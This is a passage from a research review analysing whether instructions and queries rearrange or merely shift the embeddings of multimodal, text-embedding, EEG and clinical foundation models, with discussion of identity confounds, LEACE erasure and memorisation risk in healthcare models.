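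The shape hypothesis fitted better than the colour hypothesis under both questions. Asking about colour lowered the fit of the shape hypothesis and raised that of the colour hypothesis, but the images were still organised mainly by shape.

Song and colleagues also subtracted one similarity table from the other. In layers 16, 19 and 22, pairs with different shapes were mostly less similar under the shape question than under the colour question, while pairs with the same shape were about as similar or more similar. The effect for colour was weaker and appeared only around layers 25 and 28.

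These difference tables are weaker evidence of rearrangement than the opposite movements of the shape and colour correlations, because a change in the vector common to all images could produce similar tables. Suppose that this vector has a squared length of 3 and is perpendicular to the rest of each embedding, which has a squared length of 1. If the remaining parts have a dot product of 0.8 for a same-shape pair and 0 for an unrelated pair, the cosines of the full embeddings are 0.95 and 0.75. Reducing the squared length of the common vector to 2 lowers them to 0.933 and 0.667, so the unrelated pair loses about five times as much, although the images have kept their arrangement. In this example every cosine changes by the same linear rule, so the correlations with the hypothesis tables would not change.

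Song and colleagues then tested whether these late changes affect the answer. They froze the relevant object's hidden states from a chosen layer onwards and compared the model's score for that object's colour with its score for another object's colour. Freezing narrowed the gap between the two scores whichever layer it began at, even in the last layers, and the same happened with shape. However, freezing stops every update to the object's tokens, including any unrelated to colour or shape. It also made the model less confident, which is a weaker effect than changing its answer.

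In a more specific test, Song and colleagues added a colour or shape direction to an object's tokens in layers 20, 22 and 24. This affected the gap much more when the object was the relevant one than when it was another. Together, the two tests make it likely that the model's answer depends partly on the strengthened attributes.

### Thirteen instructions for the same video

In *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs*, Oota, Pahwa and colleagues (2025) used far more varied instructions. They gave models the same film clips with 13 instructions, such as to caption the video, explain a character's motives, or describe the emotions on screen. They mainly wanted to predict the brain activity of four people who had watched the films, but they also examined how the embeddings depended on the instruction.

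For that analysis, they compared two versions of Qwen 2.5 VL, one with only general pretraining and one further trained to follow instructions. In each of 29 layers, they calculated how similar the model's representations were for each of the 78 pairs of instructions. They then correlated these similarities with how similar the instructions were in meaning, measured with a separate text-embedding model.

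They also clustered the 13 representations and compared the clusters with two other groupings of the instructions, one by kind of task and one by meaning. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

| Measure | Layer 5 | Layer 14 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with meaning, pretrained version | 0.690 | 0.680 | 0.777 |
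| Correlation with meaning, instruction-trained version | 0.077 | 0.130 | 0.143 |
| Agreement with task groups, instruction-trained version | −0.003 | 0.010 | 0.042 |
| Agreement with meaning groups, instruction-trained version | −0.132 | −0.132 | −0.132 |

In the pretrained version, instructions with similar meanings had similar representations. In the instruction-trained version, this correlation was weak, and it was not statistically significant in any layer after Oota and colleagues corrected for testing 29 layers. They conclude that this version groups instructions by task instead of by wording.

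The first half of that conclusion has little support. Agreement with the task groups was close to zero, about what random groups would give. It looks high only in comparison with agreement with the meaning groups, which was below zero. Oota and colleagues also show t-SNE maps in which the tasks seem to separate, but a map of 13 points is weak evidence when the agreement index is near zero. The evidence for weaker dependence on wording is much clearer.

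This similarity table compares instructions, while the EveryQuery tables in the previous section compared patients. Two instructions that have similar average effects may still arrange the videos differently, and this table can't show whether they do.

Oota and colleagues used linear regression to predict activity at each point of the brain's surface from the embeddings. They standardised the embeddings first, so adding the same vector to all the embeddings for an instruction would not change the predictions. Still, the instruction to summarise the storyline gave the best prediction at 28.3% of the points in the posterior cingulate cortex, and the one about emotions did at 26.4% of the points in the middle frontal gyrus. If every instruction were equally good, each would give the best prediction at about 7.7% of points. Different instructions must therefore have given embeddings with different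 information about the clips.

But the information may come from what the model wrote. Oota and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the model's answer, and the answers differed greatly between instructions. For a clip from *The Wolf of Wall Street*, one model's caption was a single sentence about a man in a suit talking in a bar. Asked to summarise the storyline, the same model named the film and retold the main character's career, most of which the clip does not show. Embeddings of these two answers would differ even if the model had represented the clip in the same way. EveryQuery and the models in Song and colleagues' experiments write no answer before their embeddings are read.

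### Adding an instruction to a text

A text-embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, called its embedding. The usual way to give it an instruction is to put the instruction before the text and embed both together, as InstructOR and Qwen3-Embedding do. Their developers trained them on texts with instructions by contrastive learning, which moves a text's embedding towards that of its correct match and away from those of other texts. InBedder (2024) instead treats the instruction as a question about the text and uses a representation of the answer as the embedding.

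When the task is to group or compare texts, every text gets the same instruction. A search engine usually adds the instruction only to the query. It embeds its documents once, without an instruction, and uses those embeddings for every task.

Shifting all the texts by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged, so it doesn't help to group them differently. In a search, only the search queries move, so a shift can completely change which documents are nearest. For example, if every answer lay 3 units to the right of its question, an instruction to find answers would only have to move all questions 3 units to the right. Good search results therefore can't show that an instruction rearranges the queries.

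### Tests of whether similarities follow the instruction

The InBedder paper includes a set of instruction-awareness tests that later work has adopted. The clearest uses triplets of customer messages. Suppose one customer is confused about exchange rates, a second is confused about a lost card, and a third asks calmly about exchange rates. The first message should be closer to the second when the question is how the customer feels, and closer to the third when the question is what the customer needs.

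Luo and Chatziafratis (2026), in *Lend Me Your Eyes*, count a triplet as correct under question *q* if

$$s_q(a,b)>s_q(a,c)$$

Here *s_q* is the cosine similarity of two messages when the embedder processes both under question *q*. Message *b* has the same answer as message *a* only for *q*, while *c* has the same answer as *a* only for the other question. Each question has 2,038 triplets, and the score is the sum of the percentages of correct triplets for the two questions.

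The two questions use the same messages with *b* and *c* exchanged. An embedder that ignores the question is right exactly once per triplet and scores 100, while one that always follows the question scores 200. As with the three patients in the previous section, the nearest neighbour has to change with the question. A shift would also score 100 if the test used distances. (With cosines a shift could change some comparisons, but it would need a lucky direction to get most of them right.)

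Another test checks whether clusters follow the instruction. It uses 2,144 newspaper articles with labels for topic and for country. The embedder processes every article under a question about topic and again under a question about location. A standard clustering method then divides each set of embeddings into as many groups as there are labels. The V-measure compares these groups *K* with the correct labels *Y*:

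$$V=100\cdot\frac{2\,I(K;Y)}{H(K)+H(Y)}$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and *I* is how much knowing an article's group reduces uncertainty about its label. *V* is 100 if the groups match the labels exactly and 0 if they give no information about them. Luo and Chatziafratis centre each set of embeddings before they cluster it, which removes any shift.

In the similarity test, each sentence pair has its own instruction and a label for whether the two sentences match in the respect the instruction specifies. The score is the rank correlation between the labels and the cosine similarities. Because the test ranks pairs with many different instructions together, a shift in the embeddings caused by one instruction can distort the score. If an instruction adds a long common vector to both embeddings in a pair, their cosine similarity rises whether or not the sentences match.

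Putting a question in front of a text does not help an embedder that was not trained to use instructions. When Luo and Chatziafratis tried this with several such embedders, the embeddings fit the question in only about half of the triplets, as if the question had no effect. Qwen3-Embedding, which was trained with instructions, scored 190 out of 200.

Training with instructions doesn't guarantee a good result, however. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports results on a version of the triplet test scored by the harmonic mean of the accuracies for the two questions. A low accuracy on either question pulls this score down, so an embedder with 90% on one and 10% on the other gets 18. InstructOR scored 52, and two versions of InBedder scored 90 and 93. InstructOR's embeddings may well change with the instruction, but the customer messages hardly regroup as they should.

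### Bringing out what a fixed embedding already contains

Feng and colleagues started from ordinary embeddings that had been computed without any instruction, and trained a small linear map for each instruction:

$$e_q(x)=W_q\,h(x)+b_q$$

The vector *b_q* shifts all texts equally, so only the matrix *W_q* can change which texts are close together. For example, the matrix can stretch the directions in which emotions differ and shrink those in which intents differ.

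To train the map, Feng and colleagues took 3,000 texts and had the language model GPT-4o-mini summarise each one according to the instruction. They clustered the summaries, had GPT-4o-mini name the clusters, and used the names as labels for the original texts. Training then moved the embeddings of texts with the same label closer together and pushed others apart. A second term in the loss limited how much information the map discarded, by penalising it if another linear map could not recover the original embedding.

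With the UAE embedder, the map raised the triplet score from 36 to 97 and the V-measure for the newspaper articles from 53 to 74. In one example with three articles, the first was about both Britain and education, the second was about Britain, and the third was about education. Under the instruction about countries, the cosine distance between the two articles about Britain was 0.05. Under the instruction about topics, the two education articles were the closer pair, at a distance of 0.12.

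These gains can't come from a shift, so they are clear evidence of rearrangement. They also show that a fixed embedding can contain enough information to answer several questions even if its clusters reflect none of them well. But each map was trained on texts labelled for its own instruction, much as the logistic regressions on CLMBR's fixed embeddings were trained on patients labelled for one outcome, so the result is little evidence of whether a model could find the right map from the wording of an unfamiliar instruction.

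Luo and Chatziafratis avoid this training with a method that they call Attention Relay. They give a language model a text followed by a question, and record how much attention the position just before the answer pays to each word of the text. If *α_j^h* is the attention to token *j* in attention head *h* (one of several attention mechanisms that run side by side in a layer), the weights are

$$w_j(x,q)=\frac{\sum_h \alpha_j^h(x,q)}{\sum_k\sum_h \alpha_k^h(x,q)}$$

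Luo and Chatziafratis then pass the weights to an ordinary embedder, which is not given the question. If the embedder averages the vectors of all tokens, the weights replace the equal weights of that average. If it takes the embedding from one token, the method multiplies that token's attention to the text by the weights. A question about feelings can therefore make "confusing" count for more than "exchange rates" in the same message.

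The language model comes in two versions here too, and attention shifts much more with the question in the version trained to follow instructions. The text's hidden states don't change at all, because the model is a causal transformer and the text comes before the question. Song and colleagues reversed this order.

Each cell in the table gives two scores, the first without and the second with weights from Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model.

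| Embedder | Newspaper clusters | Triplets | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 56.7, 67.2 | 100, 157.8 | 0, 20.3 |
| GTE-large | 56.8, 68.8 | 100, 142.3 | 0, 17.9 |
| MPNet | 56.7, 66.3 | 100, 135.6 | 0, 11.6 |
| E5-large | 54.3, 67.1 | 100, 125.3 | 0, 7.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, no instruction | 55.9, 64.6 | 100, 142.6 | 0, 18.2 |

The method gives parts of the text new weights but adds no vector for the question. It could produce a shift only if the weights favoured similar words in every text, and such a shift would not help with the triplets. When Luo and Chatziafratis shuffled the weights among the words of a text, at most about a third of the gain remained. Removing the tenth of the words with the highest weights eliminated most of the gain. The gain therefore depends on which words the method weights most heavily for each question.

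The clusters in a set of embeddings can change a great deal while a linear probe extracts the same fact about as well as before. Luo and Chatziafratis trained such a probe to predict an article's country from its embedding. Without the weights, the probe was right for 94% to 96% of the articles. Adding the weights changed that accuracy by no more than one percentage point but raised the V-measure for location by 15 to 27 points.

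In one test, however, the weights also raised the probe's accuracy, by 3 to 11 points. The test used short sentences that mention several people, places or organisations, and the label was the type of one of them. Averaging over the whole sentence had diluted the information about that one name, and the weights restored some of it.

When Qwen3-Embedding receives the instruction in the normal way, it outperforms all of these on the triplets (190) and roughly matches the best on the newspaper clusters (68.4), but it scores −1.7 on sentence similarity. Luo and Chatziafratis speculate that because its training uses one instruction for a whole task, the model learns to shift every embedding of the task instead of picking out the relevant words.

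A shift alone can't explain a score of 190 on the triplets, so the model must rearrange texts, at least for instructions of a familiar kind. It may also shift them. A shift that differs between instructions would disturb the similarity test, where pairs with different instructions are ranked together, but would do little harm when all texts have the same instruction. One could test this by subtracting each instruction's average embedding before calculating the cosines, if enough sentences share the instruction.

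### Search instructions that hardly seem to matter

In *Your Prompt Should Do More*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) measured how far and in which direction instructions move the embeddings of search queries. They tested eight embedders on finding the answer to a science question and on finding the translation of an English sentence in one of eight languages. They used 47 instructions for the first task and 51 for the second. Many had nothing to do with the task, and one was random typing.

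According to Myntti and colleagues, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy found in 2025 that unrelated instructions can work well in tests of embeddings, and that instructions move embeddings in unexplained ways. Myntti and colleagues also found that unrelated instructions can score well. For each embedder, they took the top-scoring instructions, in the same number as there were relevant instructions. On the science questions, relevant instructions made up less than half of this top group for seven of the eight embedders. One of the strongest embedders had the random typing in its top group. Relevant instructions still did better as a group in nearly every case, so the wording had some effect.

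They used three measures of movement. Let *h*(*x*) be the embedding of a search query without an instruction, *h*(*x*, *q*) its embedding with instruction *q*, and *t* the embedding of the correct document. Averaged over all search queries, the measures are

$$\text{displacement}=1-\cos\big(h(x),\,h(x,q)\big)$$
$$\text{similarity improvement}=\cos\big(h(x,q),\,t\big)-\cos\big(h(x),\,t\big)$$
$$\text{angulation}=\cos\big(h(x,q)-h(x),\;t-h(x)\big)$$

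Displacement measures how far the instruction moves the query. Similarity improvement is positive if the query ends up more similar to the correct document. Angulation is 1 if the query moves straight towards the document and 0 if it moves at a right angle to that direction.

Instructions that moved the queries less usually gave better results. The rank correlation between how far an instruction moved the queries and its score was between −0.59 and −0.85 for seven of the eight embedders on the science questions, and between −0.32 and −0.84 for all eight on translation. With Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, most of the relevant instructions for the science questions made the queries less similar to their answers. These embedders seem to find answers mostly because a question and its answer are about the same thing, and the instruction seems to add little.

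Ordinary tests miss this weakness because their collections contain only possible answers. Myntti and colleagues added a paraphrase of each search query to the collection. A paraphrase is very similar to the query but does not answer or translate it, so an embedder has to use the instruction to avoid ranking it first. They counted how often the correct document ranked first and took the best result across all instructions and languages.

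On translation, adding the paraphrases lowered the share for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B from 0.977 to 0.500. The shares for two other embedders, multilingual-E5-large-instruct and Harrier, fell only from about 0.99 to just over 0.95. On the science questions, every embedder's share was 0.07 or lower with the paraphrases, but the highest share without them was only 0.21.

Myntti and colleagues attribute this to training, in which the wrong documents are rarely paraphrases of the query. A model is therefore not penalised for keeping the query's embedding in the same place when the instruction changes. To test this explanation, they trained Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B further and included a paraphrase of the query among the wrong documents in half of the examples. They also trained it to find the paraphrase when the instruction asked for a text with the same meaning, so the right choice depended on the instruction.

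| Task | Paraphrases in the collection | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the paragraph that answers a question | No | 0.724 | 0.706 |
| Finding the paragraph that answers a question | Yes | 0.014 | 0.470 |
| Finding a translation | No | 0.844 | 0.837 |
| Finding a translation | Yes | 0.102 | 0.569 |

The same training without paraphrases among the wrong documents brought no such improvement. When paraphrases were included, instructions moved the queries further and more directly towards the correct documents. So a model may learn to use its instructions only if training penalises it for ignoring them, as EveryQuery's training does by pairing patients and codes at random.

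### How much of the movement all inputs share

The studies differ in whether they can separate a shift from a rearrangement.

| Result | Reading | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger colours and shapes (Song and colleagues) | Rearrangement | Objects with different shapes move apart |
| Difference tables (Song and colleagues) | Unclear | A shorter common vector gives a similar pattern |
| Similarities between 13 instructions (Oota and colleagues) | Unclear | They compare instructions, not videos |
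| Predicted brain activity (Oota and colleagues) | Rearrangement, perhaps due to the written answers | Standardising removes any shift |
| Linear map for each instruction (Feng and colleagues) | Rearrangement | The constant vector cancels between texts |
| Triplets (Luo and Chatziafratis) | Rearrangement | The nearest message changes with the question |
| Low score on sentence similarity (Luo and Chatziafratis) | Possibly a shift | Common vectors could disturb the ranking |
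| Movement of search queries (Myntti and colleagues) | Unclear | Each query's movement enters the average separately |

None of these results demonstrates a pure shift. The measures from the search study come closest to describing one, but their averages would be the same if every query moved by one common vector or if each moved equally far in a direction of its own. The same embeddings could settle this. If *d*(*x*) is the movement of input *x* when one instruction replaces another, the share of the movement that all inputs have in common is

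$$S=\frac{\big\|\,\text{mean}_x\; d(x)\,\big\|^2}{\text{mean}_x\,\|d(x)\|^2}$$

*S* is 1 for a pure shift and close to 0 if the movements of different inputs cancel out. In the simplified case with six equally common colours, *S* would be 0 for Song and colleagues' mark, because as many objects lose the mark as gain it when the question changes from red to blue.

For EveryQuery's first version, we estimate from the published mean cosines that *S* is about 0.93 between two typical queries. This is the query effect divided by the sum of the query effect and the interaction (0.26/0.28). Because the published means are rounded, *S* could be anywhere from about 0.88 to 0.98. Roughly nine-tenths of the squared movement between two queries is therefore the same for every patient.

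## Models whose embeddings are organised by individual

In models of brain recordings, embeddings tend to group by person, the opposite of the pattern in EveryQuery. These models receive no query, so the comparison is between grouping by person and grouping by a label, which may be a diagnosis or a mental state such as doing arithmetic. Information about the label can reach the embedding only through the recording, whereas a query is given directly as input, so labels plausibly affect embeddings much less than queries do.

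### How much of the variance comes from the person

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Developers pretrain EEG models on thousands of hours of unlabelled recordings, usually by hiding parts of the signal and training the model to fill them in. In *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) audited three of these models: LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE. They cut recordings from four datasets into five-second windows and computed an embedding of every window with each model.

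For each grouping *g* of the windows, by person or by label, they calculated the share of the variance that the grouping explains:

$$\text{share}_g=\frac{\sum_c n_c\,\|\bar f_c-\bar f\|^2}{\sum_i \|f_i-\bar f\|^2}$$

Here *f_i* is the embedding of window *i*, *f̄* is the average embedding over all windows, and *f̄_c* is the average over the *n_c* windows in group *c*. The residual is what neither grouping explains. It combines the interaction with changes from one window to the next, which the four-part split for EveryQuery separates.

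Even random numbers give a share above zero, because group averages differ by chance. With *N* windows and *S* people, the expected share for the person is (*S* − 1)/(*N* − 1). Lin and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the embeddings with random vectors of the same size. The table gives the ranges across the three models before any training on the labels.

| Label | People | Label varies within a person | Share for the person | Random baseline | Share for the label |
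|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest or mental arithmetic | 36 | Yes | 27–30% | 2.05% | 1.1–1.8% |
| Rested or 24 hours without sleep | 36 | Yes | 31–39% | 0.83% | 0.5–2.2% |
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 65 | No | 46–59% | 0.66% | 4.6–6.6% |
| Higher or lower reported stress | 14 | No | 18–21% | 0.29% | 1.4–2.9% |

(The stress data cover 17 people, but three of them had different labels at different times, and Lin and colleagues left them out of this analysis.)

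The person's share was 13 to 89 times the random baseline across the 12 pairs of model and dataset. These ratios depend heavily on the size of the dataset. The person's share is smallest in the stress data, but the ratios there are 63 to 71 because the data contain many windows from few people. The arithmetic data have larger shares but ratios of only 13 to 15.

A high ratio also doesn't show that the person matters more than the label. In the arithmetic data, the label's share is about 19 to 31 times what chance would give under the same baseline. The person's share is larger in absolute terms partly because the averages for 36 people can differ in many more ways than the averages for two labels. Both ratios are probably too high, because the baseline treats windows as independent, while windows from one recording also resemble each other for temporary reasons, such as how the electrodes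 were placed that day. In ten of the 12 pairs, the person explained less than half of the variance.

Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models by training them further on the labels. The person's share rose in all 12 pairs, by 10 to 63 percentage points. The label's share rose by 0.6 to 8.4 points for arithmetic and Alzheimer's disease, for which earlier research had established EEG signs that people share. For sleep loss and stress, which have no established sign of this kind, the label's share changed by between −1.9 and +0.8 points. Fine-tuning improved accuracy on new people in only three of the 12 pairs.

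They explain this as fine-tuning strengthening whichever directions already have the most variance. The way they collected the embeddings may also have contributed. In a related test, they pooled embeddings from five separately fine-tuned models, each applied to different people. If they also pooled embeddings this way to calculate the variance shares, any difference between the five models would be counted as a difference between people.

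Lin and colleagues also checked whether the change of state moves everyone's embeddings in the same direction, using the two datasets with both states from every person. They subtracted each person's average embedding in one state from their average in the other, then calculated the cosine between these differences for every pair of people. If everyone's embeddings moved in the same direction, the mean cosine would be 1. It was 0.07 to 0.15 for arithmetic and about 0 for sleep loss. Noise in the averages lowers these figures, but they still contrast sharply with EveryQuery, where we estimated that about nine-tenths of the squared movement between two queries is the same for every patient.

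The information about the person comes from the EEG signal itself. In *DEFT*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that a linear classifier could identify people from raw EEG features, and did so more accurately from CBraMod's embeddings. Pretraining improved recognition of the task labels much less. Lin and colleagues traced part of the information about the person to the background of the EEG spectrum, the smooth decline in power from low to high frequencies, which differs between people and is fairly stable within each person. Removing this background from the recordings lowered identification accuracy by 9 to 19 points for LaBraM and CBraMod but by at most 1.2 points for REVE, so identification from REVE's embeddings must depend on something else.

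### Erasing the person from the embedding

If information about the person makes the label harder to predict, removing it should help. Lin and colleagues tested this with LEACE, which finds the smallest linear change to the embeddings that prevents any linear classifier from recovering a chosen property. The average embeddings of 36 people differ along at most 35 directions, and LEACE removes those differences.

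Before erasure, a linear classifier identified people with 59% to 99.5% accuracy. After erasure, it did no better than chance in any of the 12 pairs. A small neural network, which can also use nonlinear patterns, still reached 56% with REVE on the sleep data and 40% with REVE on the stress data. In the other ten pairs, it reached at most 12%.

Erasing information about the individual made it easier to tell arithmetic from rest, raising accuracy by 12 points for LaBraM, 6 for CBraMod and 7.4 for REVE. Accuracy also rose by 4 to 27 points across all three models on three other datasets with established EEG signs. On two datasets without such signs, the change ranged from −18 to +5 points. Erasure therefore seems to help when people share an EEG sign, but can reduce accuracy otherwise.

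The test works only if the label varies within a person. Suppose each embedding has two entries. The first differs between people, and the second increases by 2 when a person does arithmetic. Erasing the first entry removes the differences between people but keeps the effect of arithmetic. Now suppose two healthy people have first entries of 1 and 2, two people with Alzheimer's disease have 5 and 6, and all four have the same second entry. Erasing the first entry now removes the information about diagnosis too.

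This happens with any label that belongs to the person. The average embedding for a diagnosis is an average over people, so the difference between two diagnoses always lies within the directions that LEACE erases. Lin and colleagues therefore report no change in accuracy for the Alzheimer's and stress data.

### One label per person

The same problem makes a good score hard to interpret. A model that separates 36 people with Alzheimer's disease from 29 healthy people may be using a sign of the disease or personal traits that happen to differ between the groups. Recording the same people again would not help, because their diagnoses would be the same. Lin and colleagues recommend recording each person in both states where the label allows it. Where it doesn't, as with dementia, they call for independent evidence that the features a model uses reflect the disease. Recording more people would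 also reduce chance differences between the groups, but not systematic ones such as age.

EveryQuery's evaluation avoids this problem for queries because every patient has an embedding under every query. Unlike diagnoses, queries don't divide patients into separate groups, so differences between patients can't explain the query effect.

Pairing every patient with every query does not separate the effect of the patient from the effect of the answer. At a given moment, each patient has one correct answer to the query about kidney injury, just as each person in the Alzheimer's data has one diagnosis. If the embeddings of patients who later have kidney injury lie together under that query, the cause could be a specific sign of kidney disease or some general trait of those patients. Embedding the same patients at several moments, between which their answers change, would help to separate the two.

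### Training for invariance

*Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis* (Dou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents INCEPT, a model trained on about 11,000 hours of clinical EEG. Training makes embeddings similar across several views of one recording, such as a long segment from many electrodes, a shorter one from fewer electrodes and one with parts hidden. The embedding should therefore be invariant across views of the same recording, and hence of the same person. Another part of the training spreads the embeddings of different people apart, although the word "invariance" might suggest that the model ignores who the person is.

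Such training should group embeddings by person, and Dou and colleagues found that it did. In recordings of 109 people who imagined four kinds of movement, the embeddings grouped mainly by person. Embeddings from the same person were slightly closer together when the imagined movement was also the same. In dementia data with three diagnostic groups, distances were smallest within a person, larger between people with the same diagnosis, and largest between people with different diagnoses.

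They also trained a version only to fill in hidden parts of the signal. On the dementia data, the distances between its embeddings were all small and hard to tell apart, while the versions trained for invariance grouped the embeddings more clearly by person. Centring the embeddings first would show whether a common direction caused the small distances. On four datasets, the full model's scores after fine-tuning averaged 19% higher in relative terms than those of the version without invariance training. Clearer grouping by person went together with better predictions, including of diagnosis, though the training could have improved both separately.

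### A useful summary or a shortcut

Dou and colleagues conclude that a good EEG model should be "subject-sensitive rather than subject-agnostic". A change of state often appears as a departure from a person's own baseline, so a model needs to represent that baseline. Many medical questions also concern lasting traits, and a stable summary of the patient, such as CLMBR's fixed embedding, can be used for all of them.

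Losing such a summary can make predictions worse. In *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot*, Marraffini, Mahuas and colleagues (2026) predicted people's scores on cognitive tests using models of functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen. For models that take the signal itself as input, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was at most 0.18 in one dataset and close to zero in the other. A simple regression on the correlations between brain regions reached 0.31 to 0.39. Marraffini and colleagues suggest that pretraining concentrates on the largest sources of variance, such as heartbeat, breathing and head movement, rather than on the differences between people that predict cognition.

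But information about the person can also be a shortcut that fails on new people. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation on the stress data whose best run had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two labels) of 0.90. The training and test data included recordings of the same people, most of whom always have the same label, so a model could score well by recognising them. When Lin and colleagues tested only on people absent from training, the three models scored 0.43 to 0.50, no better than guessing.

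Deng and colleagues tried to keep the information about the person while preventing the classifier from relying on it. Their method splits the embedding into one part that should stay constant within a recording and group by person, and another that the classifier uses. The method raised balanced accuracy by an average of 0.046 (95% interval 0.024 to 0.075) over ordinary fine-tuning across 24 pairs of model and dataset, all tested on new people.

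It is less clear that separating out the person caused the gain. With CBraMod on a speech dataset, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.67 and the full method 0.69, but removing any one of five components lowered the score to about 0.5. If the gain came simply from separating person and task, a partly working version probably wouldn't score so far below ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't separate them.

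### Privacy

Embeddings that group by person can reveal whom they came from. Using REVE's embeddings of five seconds of EEG, a linear classifier identified the right person in each dataset with at least 97% accuracy. The classifier was trained on other recordings or segments from the same people and had only a few dozen candidates to choose from.

EveryQuery's embeddings might carry a similar risk. We estimated that, after centring, one patient's embeddings under two queries are much closer together than the embeddings of different patients. If a hospital released unnamed embeddings for two studies with different queries, someone might be able to match patients across the studies, even patients who were never in the training data.

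A separate risk is that a model memorises its training patients. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, designed six tests for this and applied them to EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV that generates continuations of a patient's record. In the first test, they gave the model increasingly long portions of a real record and compared its continuations with what had followed. The continuations became more accurate as the portions grew longer, but the closest matches consisted mostly of routine laboratory tests with normal results.

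In the second test, Tonekaboni and colleagues removed from the prompt any codes directly related to a sensitive diagnosis, then flagged the patient if more than 30% of the generated continuations contained that diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | AUROC from age alone | AUROC from 50 codes | Correct flags from 50 codes | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.548 | 0.742 | 23 | 41% |
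| Substance abuse | 0.622 | 0.751 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental health | 0.604 | 0.724 | 202 | 72% |

Age alone produced no flags. The better results with 50 codes do not necessarily come from memory, since a model that had learned only general medicine would also improve with more information. In one case the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is a reasonable inference. Tonekaboni and colleagues were more worried about a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom 31% of continuations included alcohol abuse.

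To distinguish memorisation from general knowledge, they changed the ages of flagged patients and left the other codes alone. In two examples, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions stayed similar for nearby ages, which suggests that the model had not tied the diagnosis to one individual. They also tried to use the model's token probabilities to detect whether a record had been in the training data, and found no significant difference between patients in the training data and other patients.

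Only one test examined the embeddings directly. A classifier trained to predict the sensitive diagnoses from them had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the model's own continuations reached 0.67 to 0.75 from prompts of the same lengths. The model evidently extracts some relevant information from those prompts, so the classifier may have missed it, or the embeddings may have come from a point in the model where that information was hard to read.

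The last test used diagnosis and procedure codes that appear only once in the training data, since they could identify a patient. Prompts with an age and one of these codes produced two worrying cases, sedative dependence and a mild manic episode. Both codes already point to substance abuse or mental illness, so the model could have made these predictions without memorising the patient's data.

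## Whether organisation by query shows that a model uses the query

Chandak and colleagues used their clusters to decide whether EveryQuery "genuinely conditions its representations on the query" or computes a fixed embedding of the patient and leaves the query to a separate readout for each task. The embeddings rule out the second design. They are much weaker evidence that the model has learned to condition on the query, meaning that the query determines which facts about the patient affect the answer, and how.

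### What the embeddings rule out

If a patient's embedding didn't depend on the query, same-patient pairs would have a mean cosine of exactly 1. In EveryQuery's first version the mean was 0.72, so the embedding must change with the query. This conclusion holds even if all embeddings share a common direction, base rates are unequal or the map is misleading, because one patient with two different embeddings is enough to rule out a fixed embedding.

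This deduction requires only a same-patient mean below 1, not clustering by query. An untrained copy of the network would also pass this test, so passing it can't show what the model learned.

Chandak and colleagues go further, concluding that the query changes the representation through attention and is not a "post-hoc selector over a fixed patient summary". They also suggest that the clusters help explain why the model works on codes withheld from training, since a new code close to one used in training could produce similar attention patterns.

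But a fixed patient summary with a query label attached also changes with the query. Such an embedding can give the same answers as a fixed embedding with separate readouts. We take the summary *e*(*x*), append a label *t*(*q*), and train one shared network *r* to imitate all the separate readouts:

$$r\big(e(x),\,t(q)\big)=r_q\big(e(x)\big)$$

A large enough network can approximate this as closely as we like for any finite list of queries. It would also treat a new code much like a familiar one if their labels were similar, so a model can give good answers for new codes without the query changing how it reads the record.

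The label can have any length. Suppose that the patients' summaries are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, and that the queries' labels are perpendicular too and have length 0.5. The cosine is then 0.8 for same-patient pairs and 0.2 for same-query pairs. If we multiply every label by 4 and divide the readout's weights on the label by 4, the two cosines swap. The embeddings then group by query instead of by patient, but the model's answers stay the same.

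Training doesn't set these lengths at random, so real models whose embeddings group more strongly by query might also use the query more. Testing this would require comparing many models.

### A model that ignores the patient

A model could give all patients the same embedding under a given query, with a readout that turns this embedding into the overall frequency of the event. The same-query cosine would be 1 and the query would account for all the variance, so the embeddings would be perfectly organised by query. But the model would use nothing in the record. Within each task, every patient would have the same predicted risk, so every comparison between a patient who has the event and one who doesn't would be a tie. Ties count as half, so the AUROC would be 0.5 on every task.

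Training rewards a model for learning these frequencies. Suppose 1% of patients go on to receive one code and 30% go on to receive another. A model that predicts 15.5% for both codes for every patient has an average log loss, the usual training penalty for wrong probabilities, of 0.431. Predicting each code's own frequency instead reduces the loss by nearly a quarter, to 0.333, without using any information about the patients.

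A researcher could miss the failure by pooling the patients for both codes and calculating one AUROC. This model would then score 0.78, because most of the positive cases belong to the common code. Chandak and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the AUROC for each task separately and then averaging. The first version averaged 0.843 over its 39 tasks, so it clearly uses the record. We know this from its answers rather than its clusters, because the model that ignores patients would have even tighter clusters.

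A model could also reach a high average by computing one severity score for each patient and adding a constant for each code to match its frequency. It would do well on any event that mostly happens to the sickest patients, and a random sample of hospital codes includes many such events. This model uses both the record and the query, but the query only raises or lowers the risk for all patients together. It doesn't change which facts about the patient matter, so the model ranks patients in the same order for every query.

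### Target codes that never enter the embedding

The version of September 2026 shows that a model can answer different queries well without embeddings organised by the code in question. Its transformer receives the patient's record, followed by a time window and any conditions, for example that the patient must not die within the window. We write *w* for the window and conditions together. The transformer computes an output vector *h*(*x*, *w*), and the model then compares this with the embedding *e_c* of the target code *c*:

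$$\text{score}(x,w,c)=\operatorname{sim}\big(h(x,w),\,e_c\big)$$

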